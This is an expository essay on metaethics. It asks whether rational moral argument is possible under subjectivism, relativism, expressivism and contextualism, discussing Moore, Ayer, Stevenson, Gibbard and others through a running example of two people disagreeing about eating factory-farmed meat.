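# Rational moral argument under moral subjectivism and relativism

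## What do subjectivism and relativism claim, and what does rational moral argument require?

Moral subjectivism and moral relativism are views in metaethics, the study of what moral claims mean, whether they can be true, and how anyone could know them. Metaethics does not settle which acts are right. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Metaethics* points out that two people can disagree about physician-assisted suicide while sharing a general theory of right action. People with conflicting theories of right action can likewise agree about what kind of thing morality is. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Metaethics* asks in its opening whether morality is more a matter of taste than of truth.

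Subjectivists hold that the truth of a moral claim depends on the attitudes or standards of an individual. Relativists hold that its truth or justification depends on the standards of a group. In *Subjectivism, Relativism and Contextualism*, Suikkanen treats this as merely a difference of scope. Both views oppose moral objectivism, which holds that some moral claims are true regardless of anyone's attitudes or culture.

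When people argue about morality, they give each other reasons for thinking an act wrong, point to evidence, accuse each other of inconsistency and sometimes change their minds. If wrongness depends on the standards that a person or group holds, it is unclear what two people with different standards are arguing about, and whether either could show that the other is mistaken.

Suppose Ana says that eating factory-farmed meat is wrong, and Ben denies it. Ana's moral standard forbids avoidable suffering, in animals as much as in people. Ben's counts only harm to persons, and he does not think that pigs and chickens are persons. A moral standard is the set of principles and dispositions by which a person or group ranks acts as required, permitted or forbidden. On Suikkanen's account, having one is roughly a matter of which acts a person is disposed to do or avoid, and which acts prompt blame,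 guilt, praise or admiration in her, so agreeing with a principle is not enough. Ana, for example, avoids bacon and feels guilty when she eats it, while Ben eats it without guilt.

### Truth and attitudes

Two questions separate the main metaethical positions: can moral claims be true, and, if they can, does their truth depend on attitudes?

| View | Can moral claims be true? | Does their truth depend on attitudes? |
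|---|---|---|
| Objectivism | Yes | No |
| Subjectivism | Yes | Yes, on an individual's |
| Relativism | Yes | Yes, on a group's |
| Expressivism | Not by describing anything | There is no described fact to depend on them |
| Error theory | They aim at truth and miss | They would have to be true independently of attitudes, and none are |

Expressivists hold that moral sentences express attitudes without describing them or anything else. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Anti-Realism* presents A. J. Ayer's version, in which "Stealing money is wrong" amounts to saying "Stealing money!!" in a disapproving tone. An exclamation like this cannot be false. On this account, Ana vents her disapproval of factory farming rather than reporting it. Some later philosophers in this tradition, above all Simon Blackburn, argue that speakers may call moral sentences "true" without supposing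 that any moral property exists, so the table's entry for expressivism is a simplification.

Error theorists think that Ana does make an assertion. She ascribes a property, wrongness, to eating the meat, but they think nothing has that property. Similarly, an atheist thinks that "God loves you" is an assertion, but an untrue one because there is no god. Error theory doesn't support Ben, because an error theorist will agree that eating the meat is "not wrong" only in the sense in which nothing is wrong, and will also deny that it is morally permissible.

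The remaining three views allow some moral claims to be true but differ over what makes them true. The same encyclopedia entry illustrates this with a diamond. The diamond is made of carbon regardless of anyone's opinion, and everyone could be wrong about it. But its value of $1,000 depends on people, since it would be worth more if they all thought it was. Objectivists think wrongness is like the diamond's being made of carbon, while subjectivists and relativists think it is more like the diamond's price.

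### Diversity, truth and tolerance

The table covers metaethical relativism, a view about what makes moral judgements true. "Relativism" can also mean two different claims. Descriptive relativism is the empirical claim that societies disagree deeply and widely about morality. Normative relativism is the moral claim that people should not judge or interfere with those who live by other standards.

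Descriptive relativism does not entail metaethical relativism, though many people move from one to the other as if it did. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Relativism* observes that people have held very different views about how human beings came to exist, and that there may still be one correct account. Disagreement can come from ignorance, habit, fear or self-interest on one side. Even where no amount of reasoning would settle a dispute, metaethical relativism is only one possible conclusion. A sceptic would conclude that nobody knows the moral truth, and an error theorist would conclude that there is none.

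Different practices may also conceal shared values. Herodotus tells of Greeks who burned their dead fathers and Callatiae who ate theirs, each horrified by the other's custom. In Suikkanen's retelling, both groups were showing respect.

Relativists can offer an argument to the best explanation of moral diversity. In the version that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Relativism* (2004) describes, they argue that diversity arises because societies often lack a common moral framework, and that there is usually no reason to think one side has made more factual or logical mistakes than the other. Suikkanen adds that many find the rival explanation smug, since it implies that some communities (usually one's own) are better at moral inquiry. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy questions whether the absence of an objective truth explains anything. Brazilians love soccer and Pakistanis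 prefer cricket, and nobody explains this by the lack of an objectively superior game. This reply has force, but a relativist can answer that different histories and ways of life explain moral diversity without any need for objective moral facts. Diversity is therefore evidence for relativism, and its strength depends on how many disputes would remain if everyone's mistakes were corrected.

The step from metaethical to normative relativism fails as well. If whether an act is right depends on a society's standards, so does whether tolerance is right, and an intolerant society's standards may require interference. David Wong defends both views and accepts that he needs a separate political principle to get from the first to the second.

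Relativism also differs from sensitivity to circumstances, though the two are easy to confuse. In Harman's (1978) example, Jack ought to drive on the left in England and Mary ought to drive on the right in France. One principle may cover both cases: people ought to drive on the side that law and custom designate. Similarly, Ana may think that a hunter with nothing else to eat does no wrong in killing a seal, because her standard forbids only avoidable suffering. She has applied one standard to two situations. A relativist claims that the standard itself can vary, and that the truth of moral judgments varies with it.

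David Velleman argues in LibreTexts' edition of *Foundations for Moral Relativism* that relativists must do more than deny that there is a universal morality. They must also assert that local moralities exist and are ways of being morally right or wrong, since otherwise their view is nihilism.

### Whose attitudes, and in what condition?

Suppose that Ben eats a factory-farmed pork chop and Ana says that he acted wrongly. A subjectivist has to say whose standard determines whether her claim is true. Agent subjectivists use the standard of the person who acts. Ben's standard permits eating the chop, so Ana's claim is false, whatever she feels about it. Appraiser subjectivists use the standard of the person who judges. Ana's claim is then true because her standard forbids what Ben did, and Ben's denial is also true because his standard permits it.

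Relativists divide in the same way over whose group's norms count. The philosopher David Lyons drew the distinction in 1976, and MIT OpenCourseWare's *My Notes on Lyons, “Ethical Relativism and the Problem of Incoherence”* illustrate it with a case in which Alice judges that Claudia's abortion was wrong and Barbara judges that it was not. If the norms of Claudia's group determine whether it was wrong, Alice and Barbara cannot both be right. If the norms of each judge's own group determine this, both judgements may be valid even though they seem to contradict each other. This second version, appraiser relativism, is more common and raises most of the problems about disagreement.

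Relativism, unlike subjectivism, can appeal to a shared moral code. If Ana and Ben belong to one society with one moral code, that code may settle their dispute, in which case one of them is wrong. But people rarely belong to just one group. Suikkanen counts himself a member of the moral communities of Europeans, Finns, Brits, Brummies and academics, and a relativist has to say which of these supplies the standard.

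These views can appeal either to the attitudes people have or to the attitudes they would have under better conditions. Ben has never seen the inside of a broiler shed. If his actual attitudes settle the matter, his denial is true because he does not now disapprove of eating the meat. If his idealised preferences settle it, meaning what he would want if better informed, more consistent and more reflective, his denial may already be false, because he might disapprove once he had vividly imagined how the animals live. A claim about what *merits* his approval would be different again. It would allow that even an ideally informed Ben could approve of the wrong things, which a subjectivist who accepts that Ben's response settles the matter cannot allow.

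### Four requirements

Threats, flattery and advertising can change a person's mind, but they are not rational argument. To argue rationally about meat, Ana and Ben must meet four requirements: conflict, possible error, valid inference and common ground.

*Conflict* means that Ana and Ben hold incompatible positions. They seem to, since one says "wrong" and the other says "not wrong". But if Ana were only reporting that she disapproves of eating the meat, and Ben only reporting that he does not, both reports could be true, as when two people describe the weather in different cities. Ben could then say, "What you say is true, but eating the meat isn't wrong", which Suikkanen rightly finds a very strange reply. A subjectivist needs another account of the conflict, perhaps as one between what Ana and Ben favour.

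*Possible error* means that either Ana or Ben could be mistaken. Crude subjectivism, on which whatever a person believes to be right is right for her, rules this out, but more careful versions allow it. Ana may be wrong about the facts. If some farmed animal turned out to feel nothing, her standard would not forbid eating it on grounds of suffering. Ben may be wrong about what his own standard implies. It counts harm to persons, so if crowded farms breed infections that kill people, it may condemn a practice that he has always taken it to permit. Relativists can say the same of a whole society. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on relativism sets out a reading on which the truth relative to a moral code is whatever the code's fundamental standards would actually warrant, and the society's members may not have noticed what that is. Error in the fundamental standards themselves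 is harder to allow for, because an appeal to those same standards leaves no room for it.

In a *valid inference*, the conclusion must be true whenever the premises are. Ana might argue that causing avoidable suffering is wrong, that buying factory-farmed meat causes avoidable suffering, and that buying it is therefore wrong. Subjectivists and relativists can easily account for this inference because they think moral claims have truth conditions, as other premises do. If "stealing is wrong" cannot be true or false, expressivists must explain how it can serve as a premise or follow an "if", which philosophers call the Frege–Geach problem. For subjectivists, "wrong" must refer to the same standard throughout the argument. This is no problem while Ana reasons alone, but it may become one when Ben supplies half the premises.

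*Common ground* means that each can offer a consideration that counts by standards the other accepts. Ana's argument about suffering is valid, but Ben can consistently reject it because he denies that avoidable suffering in pigs makes an act wrong. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy makes the same point with a harder case. A critic of slavery can prove her conclusion to anyone who grants that all races are equally human and that all human beings should have the same basic rights, but the proof will look question-begging to someone who denies those premises. Ana would do better to tell Ben about the infections, or about injuries to slaughterhouse workers. Ben might show Ana that growing a particular crop kills more field animals than she supposed. Neither has to adopt the other's standard to find such considerations, but they may not be weighty enough to settle the matter.

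None of this requires Ana and Ben to end up agreeing. Ben may hear a decisive argument and ignore it because he likes bacon. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy presents their case, even objectivists claim only that there is ordinarily a rational basis for overcoming moral disagreement, not that people will overcome it. Relativists can accept that this basis exists for people who share a moral framework, but they doubt that it exists where frameworks differ.

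### What "objective" can mean

Disputes over whether morality is objective often go wrong because "objective" has at least four senses, and a view can be objective in some senses but not others.

In one sense, a truth is objective if it doesn't depend on what we think or feel about the matter. Enoch uses this definition in *Why I am an Objectivist about Ethics (And Why You Are, Too)*, and tests for objectivity by asking what would still be true if our attitudes were different. If everyone wore top hats and thought them cool, they would not be out of fashion, but smoking would still cause cancer even if everyone thought it harmless. Enoch thinks discrimination against women would clearly still be wrong if everyone approved of it. He concludes only that we aim at objectivity when we talk about morality, as we often do when we talk about religion, and that we may fail to achieve it. The definition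 rules out only dependence on attitudes about the matter in question, so an objectivist can accept Ana's standard, which makes wrongness depend on animal suffering. That suffering is a mental state, but it is not an attitude towards meat-eating.

A claim may also be objective in the sense of being true for everyone. This is different from being independent of attitudes, and a moral truth could have either property without the other. Someone might believe, for example, that the universe simply binds different castes to different duties. Moral truth would then vary from group to group without depending on what anyone thinks, which is why the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on anti-realism contrasts relativism with absolutism rather than objectivism. (Relativism in the sense used for Ana and Ben does make truth depend on a group's standards, so it excludes the caste view.) Roderick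 Firth, on the other hand, identified moral properties with what would prompt the reactions of a single all-knowing and dispassionate "ideal observer", whose reactions would fix one moral truth for everybody. *Two Accounts of Moral Objectivity* (Hopster 2017) develops a related account, on which a moral judgement is objective if it holds across standpoints, even though it holds because of people's attitudes.

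In a weaker sense, moral claims are objective if people can be mistaken about them, and relativists can claim this kind of objectivity. On an agent-relativist view, if the code of a person's society permits an act, she is permitted to do it and anyone who says otherwise is mistaken. Kagan concludes in *Answering Moral Skepticism* that relativist facts are objective in one ordinary use of the term. A subjectivist can also claim this kind of objectivity if she grants that Ben can misjudge what his own standard implies.

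The most demanding sense involves categorical reasons, which apply to a person whatever she wants or has agreed to. J. L. Mackie had such reasons in mind when he denied that there are objective values. Suppose that Ben has all the facts, has made no error of logic, and cares about nothing that giving up meat would serve. Ana may still want to say that he has a reason to give it up. If all his reasons depend on what he wants, she is wrong, even if the animals suffer greatly.

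## If "wrong" only reports or expresses disapproval, can two people disagree?

In the simplest form of subjectivism, a person who calls an act wrong is reporting her own disapproval of it. G. E. Moore attacked this view in *The Objectivity of Moral Judgements*, a chapter of his *Ethics* (1912). A. J. Ayer and Charles Stevenson answered him by arguing that moral judgements express attitudes without reporting them.

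### Two true reports

Applied to Ana and Ben, Moore's argument runs as follows.

1. Suppose that someone who calls an act wrong asserts only that she disapproves of it, and that someone who calls it not wrong asserts only that he doesn't.
2. Ana says that eating factory-farmed meat is wrong, and she does disapprove of it, so what she says is true.
3. Ben says that eating it is not wrong, and he does not disapprove of it, so what he says is also true.
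4. Ben has therefore not denied anything that Ana asserted.
5. The same goes for any two people and any act, so no two people ever differ in opinion about whether an act is wrong.
6. But people sometimes do differ in opinion about this.
7. The supposition in step 1 is therefore false.

Moore compares the two reports to "I like sugar" and "I don't like sugar", which do not conflict when different people say them. Stevenson, in *The Emotive Meaning of Ethical Terms* (1937), makes the same point about Hobbes's definition of "good" as "desired by me". On that definition, if one person says "This is good" and another says "That isn't so", they mean "I desire this" and "That isn't so, for I don't". The two speakers would think they were contradicting each other only because they had confused their pronouns.

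Moore's argument depends most on step 6, which he defends by appeal to observation. He says that any fair-minded reader will admit that one person sometimes thinks an act lacks the very property another thinks it has. A subjectivist can reply that such people only seem to contradict each other, but then she must explain why competent speakers so often misunderstand their own words. She might instead accept that Ana and Ben do not contradict each other and argue, as Stevenson did, that people can disagree in some other way.

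Moore allows that disapproval may be closely tied to moral judgement. Ana may never call an act wrong unless she disapproves of it, and she may judge it wrong because she disapproves. Moore denies only that she is asserting that she disapproves. Likewise, he argues that even if moral judgements evolved from our ancestors' likes and dislikes, it does not follow that they are now about likes and dislikes.

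Relativists can avoid part of the argument by taking "wrong" to report the disapproval of the speaker's society. Two members of one society could then contradict each other, though members of different societies still could not. Moore has another objection to this version. Ana may know that most people around her approve of eating meat and still think it wrong, so she can't merely be thinking that her society disapproves.

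The view that moral judgements report the speaker's own feelings also makes moral error almost impossible. If Ana reports only her disapproval, her judgement is true whenever she has that feeling. She could go wrong only by misreading herself, for instance by sincerely calling an act right while still feeling some disapproval of it. Stevenson points out that she could prove her judgement conclusively by showing that she had not misread her attitude. How pigs live would matter only through its effect on her feelings. And if she came to approve of a meal she had condemned last year, it would now be true that the meal was right, although it used to be true that it was wrong.

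This infallibility objection is less damaging to subjectivists who appeal to a person's moral standard or idealised preferences, since Ana can be mistaken about either. Stevenson thinks adding ideal conditions only postpones the difficulty. Suppose "good" means what most people would approve of if they knew its nature and consequences. Once everyone knew the facts, a vote would settle what was good. Someone with aristocratic ideals could understand the result and still deny that the majority's approval had anything to do with goodness. Stevenson concludes that the definition builds democratic ideals into the meaning of "good". If the definition appealed instead to what Ana would approve of when fully informed, she could still ask whether that approval was warranted.

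### Arguing about the facts

Ayer, in *Language, Truth and Logic* (1936), rejects the claim that moral sentences report feelings. A person can express boredom by her tone of voice while talking about something else, without asserting that she is bored. Ayer thinks moral disapproval works the same way. If someone says "Tolerance is a virtue" and another person replies "You don't approve of it", the reply contradicts her on the subjectivist account but not on Ayer's, because on his account she made no statement about her feelings.

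Ayer thereby escapes the charge that sincere moral judgements are always true, since he thinks none are true. But he admits that Moore's argument about disagreement applies to his view as much as to subjectivism. If one person calls thrift a virtue and another calls it a vice, neither has stated anything the other could contradict. Ayer responds by denying step 6. He claims that people never really dispute questions of value, and that disputes that seem to be about value are actually about facts.

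Ayer says that when we try to win someone over, we argue that she has mistaken the agent's motive, misjudged the effects of the act or overlooked special circumstances. We hope that once she sees the facts as we do, she will feel as we do, and she often will, since most of the people we argue with had much the same moral education as us. If she accepts every fact and still disagrees, we stop arguing and say that she has a distorted or undeveloped moral sense. On Ayer's view, this means only that her values differ from ours, and we resort to such abuse because we have no argument that ours are better.

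Ayer leaves room for moral argument within a shared system of values. If Ben already condemns every practice that recklessly endangers human life, Ana can argue that factory farming is such a practice. That is a question of fact, and if she is right, consistency requires Ben to condemn factory farming. Ayer challenges anyone who doubts his account to construct an argument about value that does not reduce to an argument about logic or fact.

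That challenge is hard to meet, and many real disputes look as Ayer describes. His account is less convincing when people agree on the facts but still take opposite sides. Suppose Ana and Ben sit on a school board that must decide whether to serve factory-farmed meat. They agree about how the animals live, what the meals cost and how likely infections are, yet they vote differently. Ayer can say that their feelings differ and that they may quarrel, but it is harder to believe that they no longer disagree about anything.

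### Disagreement in attitude

Stevenson says people can disagree in two ways. They disagree in belief when their beliefs cannot both be true, and in attitude when their attitudes cannot both be satisfied. In one of his examples of disagreement in attitude, two friends want to dine together, but one wants a restaurant with music and the other wants a quiet one. In another, John's mother doesn't want him to play football because it is dangerous, and John agrees that it is dangerous but wants to play anyway.

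Disagreement in attitude is different from disagreement *about* attitudes. If Ana and Ben disagreed about whether Ana disapproves of meat-eating, they would hold conflicting beliefs about her psychology. In their moral dispute, Ana is against meat-eating and Ben is not, though each may know exactly how the other feels. Stevenson can therefore accept Moore's claim that reports of feelings do not contradict each other and still hold that Ana and Ben disagree.

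Stevenson describes a wage dispute in "The Nature of Ethical Disagreement" (1948), quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Charles Leslie Stevenson*. A union wants higher wages, the company opposes them, and neither side is content to leave the other's attitude unchanged. They may also disagree in belief about how much the cost of living has risen, how much the workers are suffering, what the company earns, and whether it could pay more and still make a profit.

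Stevenson thinks that the attitudes predominate in this dispute for two reasons, according to Oxford University Press's summary of the paper. First, they determine which beliefs are relevant, because the parties have no reason to discuss a fact that could not affect what either of them favours. Second, they determine when the dispute is over. The ethical issue is settled if the company comes to favour the raise, even if it still rejects the union's figures on the cost of living, but not if both sides accept the same figures and continue to oppose each other over the raise.

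Scientific methods can therefore settle a moral dispute only to the extent that the opposed attitudes depend on beliefs. An audit might end the argument if the company opposes the raise solely because it expects to go bankrupt, but it may change nothing if the managers simply care more about dividends than wages. Stevenson did not claim to know how many disputes are of the second kind, and how far correcting beliefs would change values is partly an empirical question. But he concluded that some disputes may have no rational resolution. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, this was apparently why Yale denied him tenure in the 1940s.

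One of Stevenson's arguments for giving attitudes this role concerns a man who says he is now fully persuaded that what he did was wrong, and is therefore more in favour of doing it again. We would hesitate to accept that he agrees with us, because we had been trying to make him disapprove. In his 1937 paper, Stevenson also imagines a munitions maker who declares that war is good. If the man meant only that he approved of war, he would not need to insist, because his listeners would readily believe him. He is trying to make them approve of it too. Stevenson compares the difference between reporting attitudes and influencing them to the difference between describing a desert and irrigating it.

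Stevenson sometimes paraphrased "This is good" as "I approve of this; do so as well", though he warned that the imperative was too blunt. It suggests that people enter moral discussions only to convert each other, when they may hope to learn from each other or make up their own minds.

Moore himself conceded in 1942 that Stevenson's view had as good a claim to be true as his own, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moore's Moral Philosophy*. He soon returned to his earlier position and said he could not imagine why he had considered abandoning it.

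Conflicting attitudes may not be enough for a disagreement. Suppose that Ben and his brother both want the last pork chop. They can't both get what they want, but neither has to think the other is mistaken, and it would be odd to say that they disagree about the chop. Bex-Priestley and Shemmer, in *A Normative Theory of Disagreement*, treat this as a continuing difficulty for expressivists, because if moral judgements resemble desires more than beliefs, it is puzzling that people think they disagree about morality. Stevenson can answer that moral attitudes make demands on other people. Ana wants Ben to disapprove of factory farming, and would not be satisfied with just avoiding the meat herself. This distinguishes her from the brothers, but a sports fan may also want everyone to support her team without thinking that other fans are mistaken.

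Subjectivists and relativists can also appeal to disagreement in attitude. Tersman (2021), in *Moral Disagreement*, notes that relativists can treat a person's moral standards as made up of attitudes and explain disagreement as a clash between those attitudes, even when both people speak truly. Moore's argument therefore refutes subjectivism only if moral disagreement requires one person to deny what the other asserts.

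### Argument and manipulation

Ana wants to change Ben's attitude. She could show him accurate reports about infections on crowded farms, or a film she has doctored to make his favourite farm look filthy. Both might work, and an account of moral argument should distinguish between them.

Stevenson calls any statement of fact a reason if a speaker thinks it likely to change attitudes, whether or not it is a good reason. Rational methods offer such reasons. For example, someone who objects to policies that burden the poor may turn against a tax when she learns that it does so. Stevenson calls the other verbal methods "persuasion", which includes metaphor, tone of voice, repetition and the emotional force of words.

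Persuasion includes what Stevenson calls persuasive definition, in which a speaker changes what a word describes while keeping its power to praise or condemn. In his example, one man says that a friend lacks culture because he has little schooling and poor grammar. Another replies that culture "in the true and full sense" means imaginative sensitivity and originality, which the friend has in abundance. Anyone who accepts this definition will tend to transfer their admiration for culture to those qualities, even though they have learned nothing new about the friend.

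This classification separates reasons from rhetoric, but not good reasons from bad ones. The false statements of fact that would come with Ana's doctored film would count as reasons in Stevenson's sense, because she expects them to change Ben's attitude. Even true statements can be irrelevant. Richard Brandt, a colleague of Stevenson's, imagined a man who turns against socialised medicine because he realises that supporting it would get him expelled from his favourite club. His reason has no bearing on whether socialised medicine is a good policy.

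According to the New World Encyclopedia, R. M. Hare wrote *The Language of Morals* (1952) partly to defend rational moral argument against the "propaganda" that he thought Stevenson's theory encouraged. Hare distinguished telling someone to do something from getting him to do it. A mother who knows that her son always does the opposite of what she says may tell him to keep the window closed to get him to open it. Her instruction, unlike the effect she intends, has logical relations to other instructions. "Close the window and open it" is inconsistent whatever effect it has on the boy. Hare concluded that moral judgements could have a logic even if their purpose was to guide action.

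Alasdair MacIntyre raised a broader objection in *After Virtue* (1981). Treating someone as a rational person means offering her what one takes to be good reasons and letting her assess them. MacIntyre argued that if moral talk only expresses the speaker's feelings and influences other people's, treating her this way is no different from manipulating her.

Stevenson answered Brandt by separating description from evaluation. Calling a consideration irrelevant sometimes means that it *ought not* to affect someone's judgement, which is itself a moral or evaluative claim. As a theorist, he described how people influence each other without claiming that every effective influence was legitimate. This answers the charge that he endorsed propaganda, but as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy observes, he gave little detail about what a judgement of relevance is.

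Simon Blackburn, a later expressivist, pointed out that people also have attitudes towards how they and others come to approve or disapprove of things. Ana may be against judging a farm from a doctored film, and admire people who look at the evidence before they decide. Another later expressivist, Allan Gibbard, argued in *Wise Choices, Apt Feelings* (1990) that a person who calls a feeling or an act rational expresses her acceptance of norms that permit it. These can include norms about which norms to accept. When Ana says that the doctored film gave Ben no good reason to change his mind, she expresses her opposition to changing one's mind that way. She can say this even if the film did change his mind and she likes the result.

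Expressivists can therefore distinguish argument from manipulation, but only by making a moral judgment. A propagandist who approves of any effective method need not be making a factual or logical mistake. MacIntyre wanted a distinction that did not rest on anyone's preferences, which expressivists cannot provide. They can still say that manipulation is wrong whoever approves of it, because Ana may disapprove of manipulation even in imagined cases where she has come to like it.

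Expressivists can explain in a similar way how someone can think her own moral views may be mistaken. Stevenson suggested in 1968 that someone who says "Many things that meet with my approval may not be right" is expressing her readiness to revise her attitudes in the light of reasons she has yet to consider. Blackburn later proposed that to think your view may be mistaken is to think that you might give it up after improving your outlook. Andy Egan objected in 2007 that this would give each person an implausible immunity to error that she denies to everyone else. Suppose that Ana has a view that would survive every change she would count as an improvement. She cannot regard it as mistaken in Blackburn's sense, but she can think that other people hold equally stable views that are wrong.

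### Moral sentences in an inference

Moral argument also needs valid inference. Consider this one:

1. Eating factory-farmed meat is wrong.
2. If eating factory-farmed meat is wrong, then serving it to guests is wrong.
3. Therefore, serving it to guests is wrong.

The argument is clearly valid. But suppose the meaning of "eating factory-farmed meat is wrong" is the disapproval a speaker expresses by saying it. Ana expresses that disapproval in the first premise. Ben can accept the second premise without disapproving of eating the meat, because he is only saying what follows if it is wrong. The words would then mean one thing in the first premise and another after "if". That would make the argument invalid, just as "The money is in the bank; the bank is beside the river; therefore the money is beside the river" is invalid if "bank" changes meaning between the premises. This is the Frege–Geach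 problem, which Peter Geach developed from an idea of Gottlob Frege's.

Subjectivists avoid this problem easily. If Ana uses "wrong" to mean "forbidden by my standard", the first premise is true if her standard forbids eating the meat. The second is false only if her standard forbids eating it but not serving it. So if both premises are true, her standard must also forbid serving it. As Suikkanen explains, subjectivists can build the truth conditions of any complex moral sentence from those of its parts in this way.

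Stevenson had a partial reply. He identified a word's emotive meaning with its stable tendency to express and arouse attitudes. "Wrong" may keep that tendency after an "if", where the speaker expresses no disapproval, just as coffee keeps its power to stimulate even when a particular cup wakes nobody. This might explain why the word keeps the same meaning throughout Ana's argument, but not why someone who accepts the premises is committed to the conclusion.

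Blackburn's explanation in *Spreading the Word* (1984) is that the second premise expresses disapproval of being against eating the meat without being against serving it. If Ana accepts both premises but does not disapprove of serving the meat, she has a combination of attitudes that she herself disapproves of. Critics replied that this seems to be the wrong kind of failing, because a smoker who disapproves of her own smoking is also at odds with herself but has not made a mistake in logic.

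Gibbard's solution is to track what each judgement rules out. Suppose that a complete set of norms must either forbid or permit each act. It could then forbid both eating and serving the meat, forbid only eating it, forbid only serving it, or permit both. Accepting the first premise rules out every set that permits eating the meat. Accepting the second rules out those that forbid only eating it. Only sets that forbid both remain, so the conclusion follows.

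This gives the right result for Ana's argument and for much more complicated ones, but it assumes that forbidding an act is inconsistent with permitting it. We can explain why two ordinary beliefs are inconsistent by saying that they cannot both be true. Gibbard cannot begin with that explanation, and critics think he still has to say why two attitudes conflict in the way that contradictory beliefs do.

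Subjectivists face a difficulty of their own when two people each supply one premise of an argument. Suppose Ana's premise is that her standard forbids eating the meat, and Ben's is that if his standard forbids eating it, his standard also forbids serving it. Both premises can be true when Ana's standard permits serving the meat and Ben's permits both eating and serving it, so it does not follow that either standard forbids serving it. If Ben's conditional also holds for Ana's standard, she can conclude that her standard forbids serving the meat, but she has then replaced his premise with one of her own.

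## Can people with different moral standards mean different things and still disagree?

Moore attacked the view that Ana is talking about her own attitudes when she calls an act wrong. Contextualists, by contrast, hold that a speaker's standard determines which property she picks out with a moral word like "wrong", but that she is not talking about the standard itself. Speakers with different standards therefore use the same word to pick out different properties. James Dreier introduced a version of this view in 1990 and called it "speaker relativism".

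### How a standard fixes what "wrong" picks out

Suikkanen compares moral words with "here". Every competent speaker knows the rule that "here" usually refers to the place where someone says it. If Ana says "It is raining here" in Leeds and Ben says the same words in Lyon, they follow the same rule but talk about different cities. Each speaker's location determines which city they mean, but neither is talking about themselves. Ana's sentence is true if it is raining in Leeds.

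On the simplest contextualist view, "wrong" refers to whatever property of acts the speaker's moral standard condemns. Ana's standard condemns causing avoidable suffering, so when she says that eating factory-farmed meat is wrong, she is saying that it causes avoidable suffering. Ben's standard condemns harming persons, so when he says that eating it is not wrong, he is saying that it harms no person. Other contextualists use the standard of the speaker's community, or whichever standard is salient in the conversation.

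This answers the complaint that, under subjectivism, an act stops being wrong once the speaker stops disapproving of it. Ana, in Leeds, can truly say "It would still be raining here if I had gone to Lyon", because by "here" she still means Leeds when she imagines being somewhere else. Similarly, she can truly say that eating the meat would still be wrong if she had grown up approving of it, because by "wrong" she still means causing avoidable suffering, and the pigs would suffer just as much in that imagined life.

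The same applies to a real change of mind. If Ana adopts Ben's standard next year, her word "wrong" will refer to a different property. She may then truly say that eating last year's pork chop was never wrong, but not that it used to be wrong and has since become right.

However, anyone can use this defence. A torturer whose standard condemns only disloyalty can say that his acts would be permissible even if he and everybody else hated them, and his claim would be as true as Ana's. Contextualists can explain why acts do not become right when attitudes change, but they have not shown that the torturer's standard is defective, except by someone else's standard.

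They also have to explain why moral judgements motivate people. Ben may believe that farming causes avoidable suffering and not care, so they need to explain why the same belief would move Ana. Dreier answers that people can think about the same property in two ways. To think of avoidable suffering as *wrong*, Ana must understand that her own motivating attitudes determine what the word refers to. So if she sincerely calls something wrong, we can expect her to be against it.

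### Three options and two rankings

Many contextualists now rely on an account of "must", "ought" and "can" that the linguist Angelika Kratzer developed from 1977 onwards. On this account, the context supplies the relevant options and a ranking of them by some standard. Each option is treated as a complete way things could go, or "possible world". "We must do X" is true if X happens in every top-ranked world, and "We may do X" is true if X happens in at least one of them.

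Suppose Ana and Ben are planning meals for a week in a cabin. They could eat farmed meat, hunted meat or no meat, and none of these options would harm any person.

| Option | Place in Ana's ranking | Place in Ben's ranking |
|---|---|---|
| No meat | First | Joint first |
| Hunted meat | Second | Joint first |
| Farmed meat | Third | Joint first |

Ana's ranking follows the amount of avoidable suffering. Ben's standard counts only harm to persons, so his three options are level.

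Ana says, "We must not eat farmed meat." This is true when she says it, because her only top-ranked option is the no-meat option, in which nobody eats farmed meat. It would be false if Ben said it, because eating farmed meat is among his top-ranked options. He can truly say, "We may eat farmed meat."

Changing the options can change the result without changing anyone's standard. If the vegetables rot and the choice is between hunted and farmed meat, hunted meat moves to the top of Ana's ranking. She could truly have said "We must not eat hunted meat" before the vegetables rotted, but not after. She excused the seal hunter for the same reason.

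Ben has not denied what Ana said. She said that farmed meat is not among the options that best avoid suffering, and he said that it is among those that best spare persons. Both are right, and each could accept the other's claim without giving up their own. Finlay, in *Disagreement Lost and Found*, calls this the problem of lost disagreement. Moore's objection to subjectivism applies here too, although Ana and Ben are no longer talking about their attitudes.

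People can face this problem even if they share a moral standard. Suikkanen discusses a case from Niko Kolodny and John MacFarlane in which rising water threatens ten miners. The miners are all in shaft A or all in shaft B, but the rescuers do not know which, and they can block only one shaft. Everyone lives if they block the right shaft, everyone dies if they block the wrong one, and one miner dies if they block neither. It seems they ought to block neither. But in all of the best possible worlds, the rescuers block a shaft and everyone survives, so Kratzer's test seems to give the wrong answer.

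Contextualists can reply that the ranking should reflect what the rescuers know. If the shafts are equally likely to contain the miners, blocking one saves five people on average, while blocking neither saves nine. Suppose an adviser who knows the miners are in shaft A says, "You ought to block A." On this view, her ranking reflects different information, so she does not contradict the rescuers' claim that they ought to block neither. Contextualists therefore need to explain how people can disagree when they have different information, as well as when they have different moral standards.

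### Disagreeing without contradicting

Contextualists usually reply that people can disagree even if their sentences are consistent. Plunkett and Sundell (2013), in *Disagreement and the Semantics of Normative and Evaluative Terms*, give an example from chemistry. One person says, "There is one proton in the nucleus of a helium atom", and another replies, "No, there are two." On a familiar account of number words, "one" means "at least one", so both sentences are literally true. But the first speaker has conveyed that there is exactly one proton, and the second rightly disagrees.

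Plunkett and Sundell use this point against an argument of R. M. Hare's. Hare imagined a missionary among cannibals who, like him, use "good" as a general word of praise. The missionary applies it to people who are meek and gentle, and the cannibals to people who are bold and collect many scalps. (They reject the stereotype but discuss the case because it has been so influential.) Hare argued that the missionary and the cannibals disagree, so "good" must mean the same to both, and he concluded that its meaning lies in the praise it expresses.

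Plunkett and Sundell deny that people must mean the same thing by their words to disagree. They think two people disagree only if they accept things that make rationally incompatible demands, but these could be beliefs, plans or preferences, and neither person has to state them literally. A contextualist must then say which incompatible things Ana and Ben accept.

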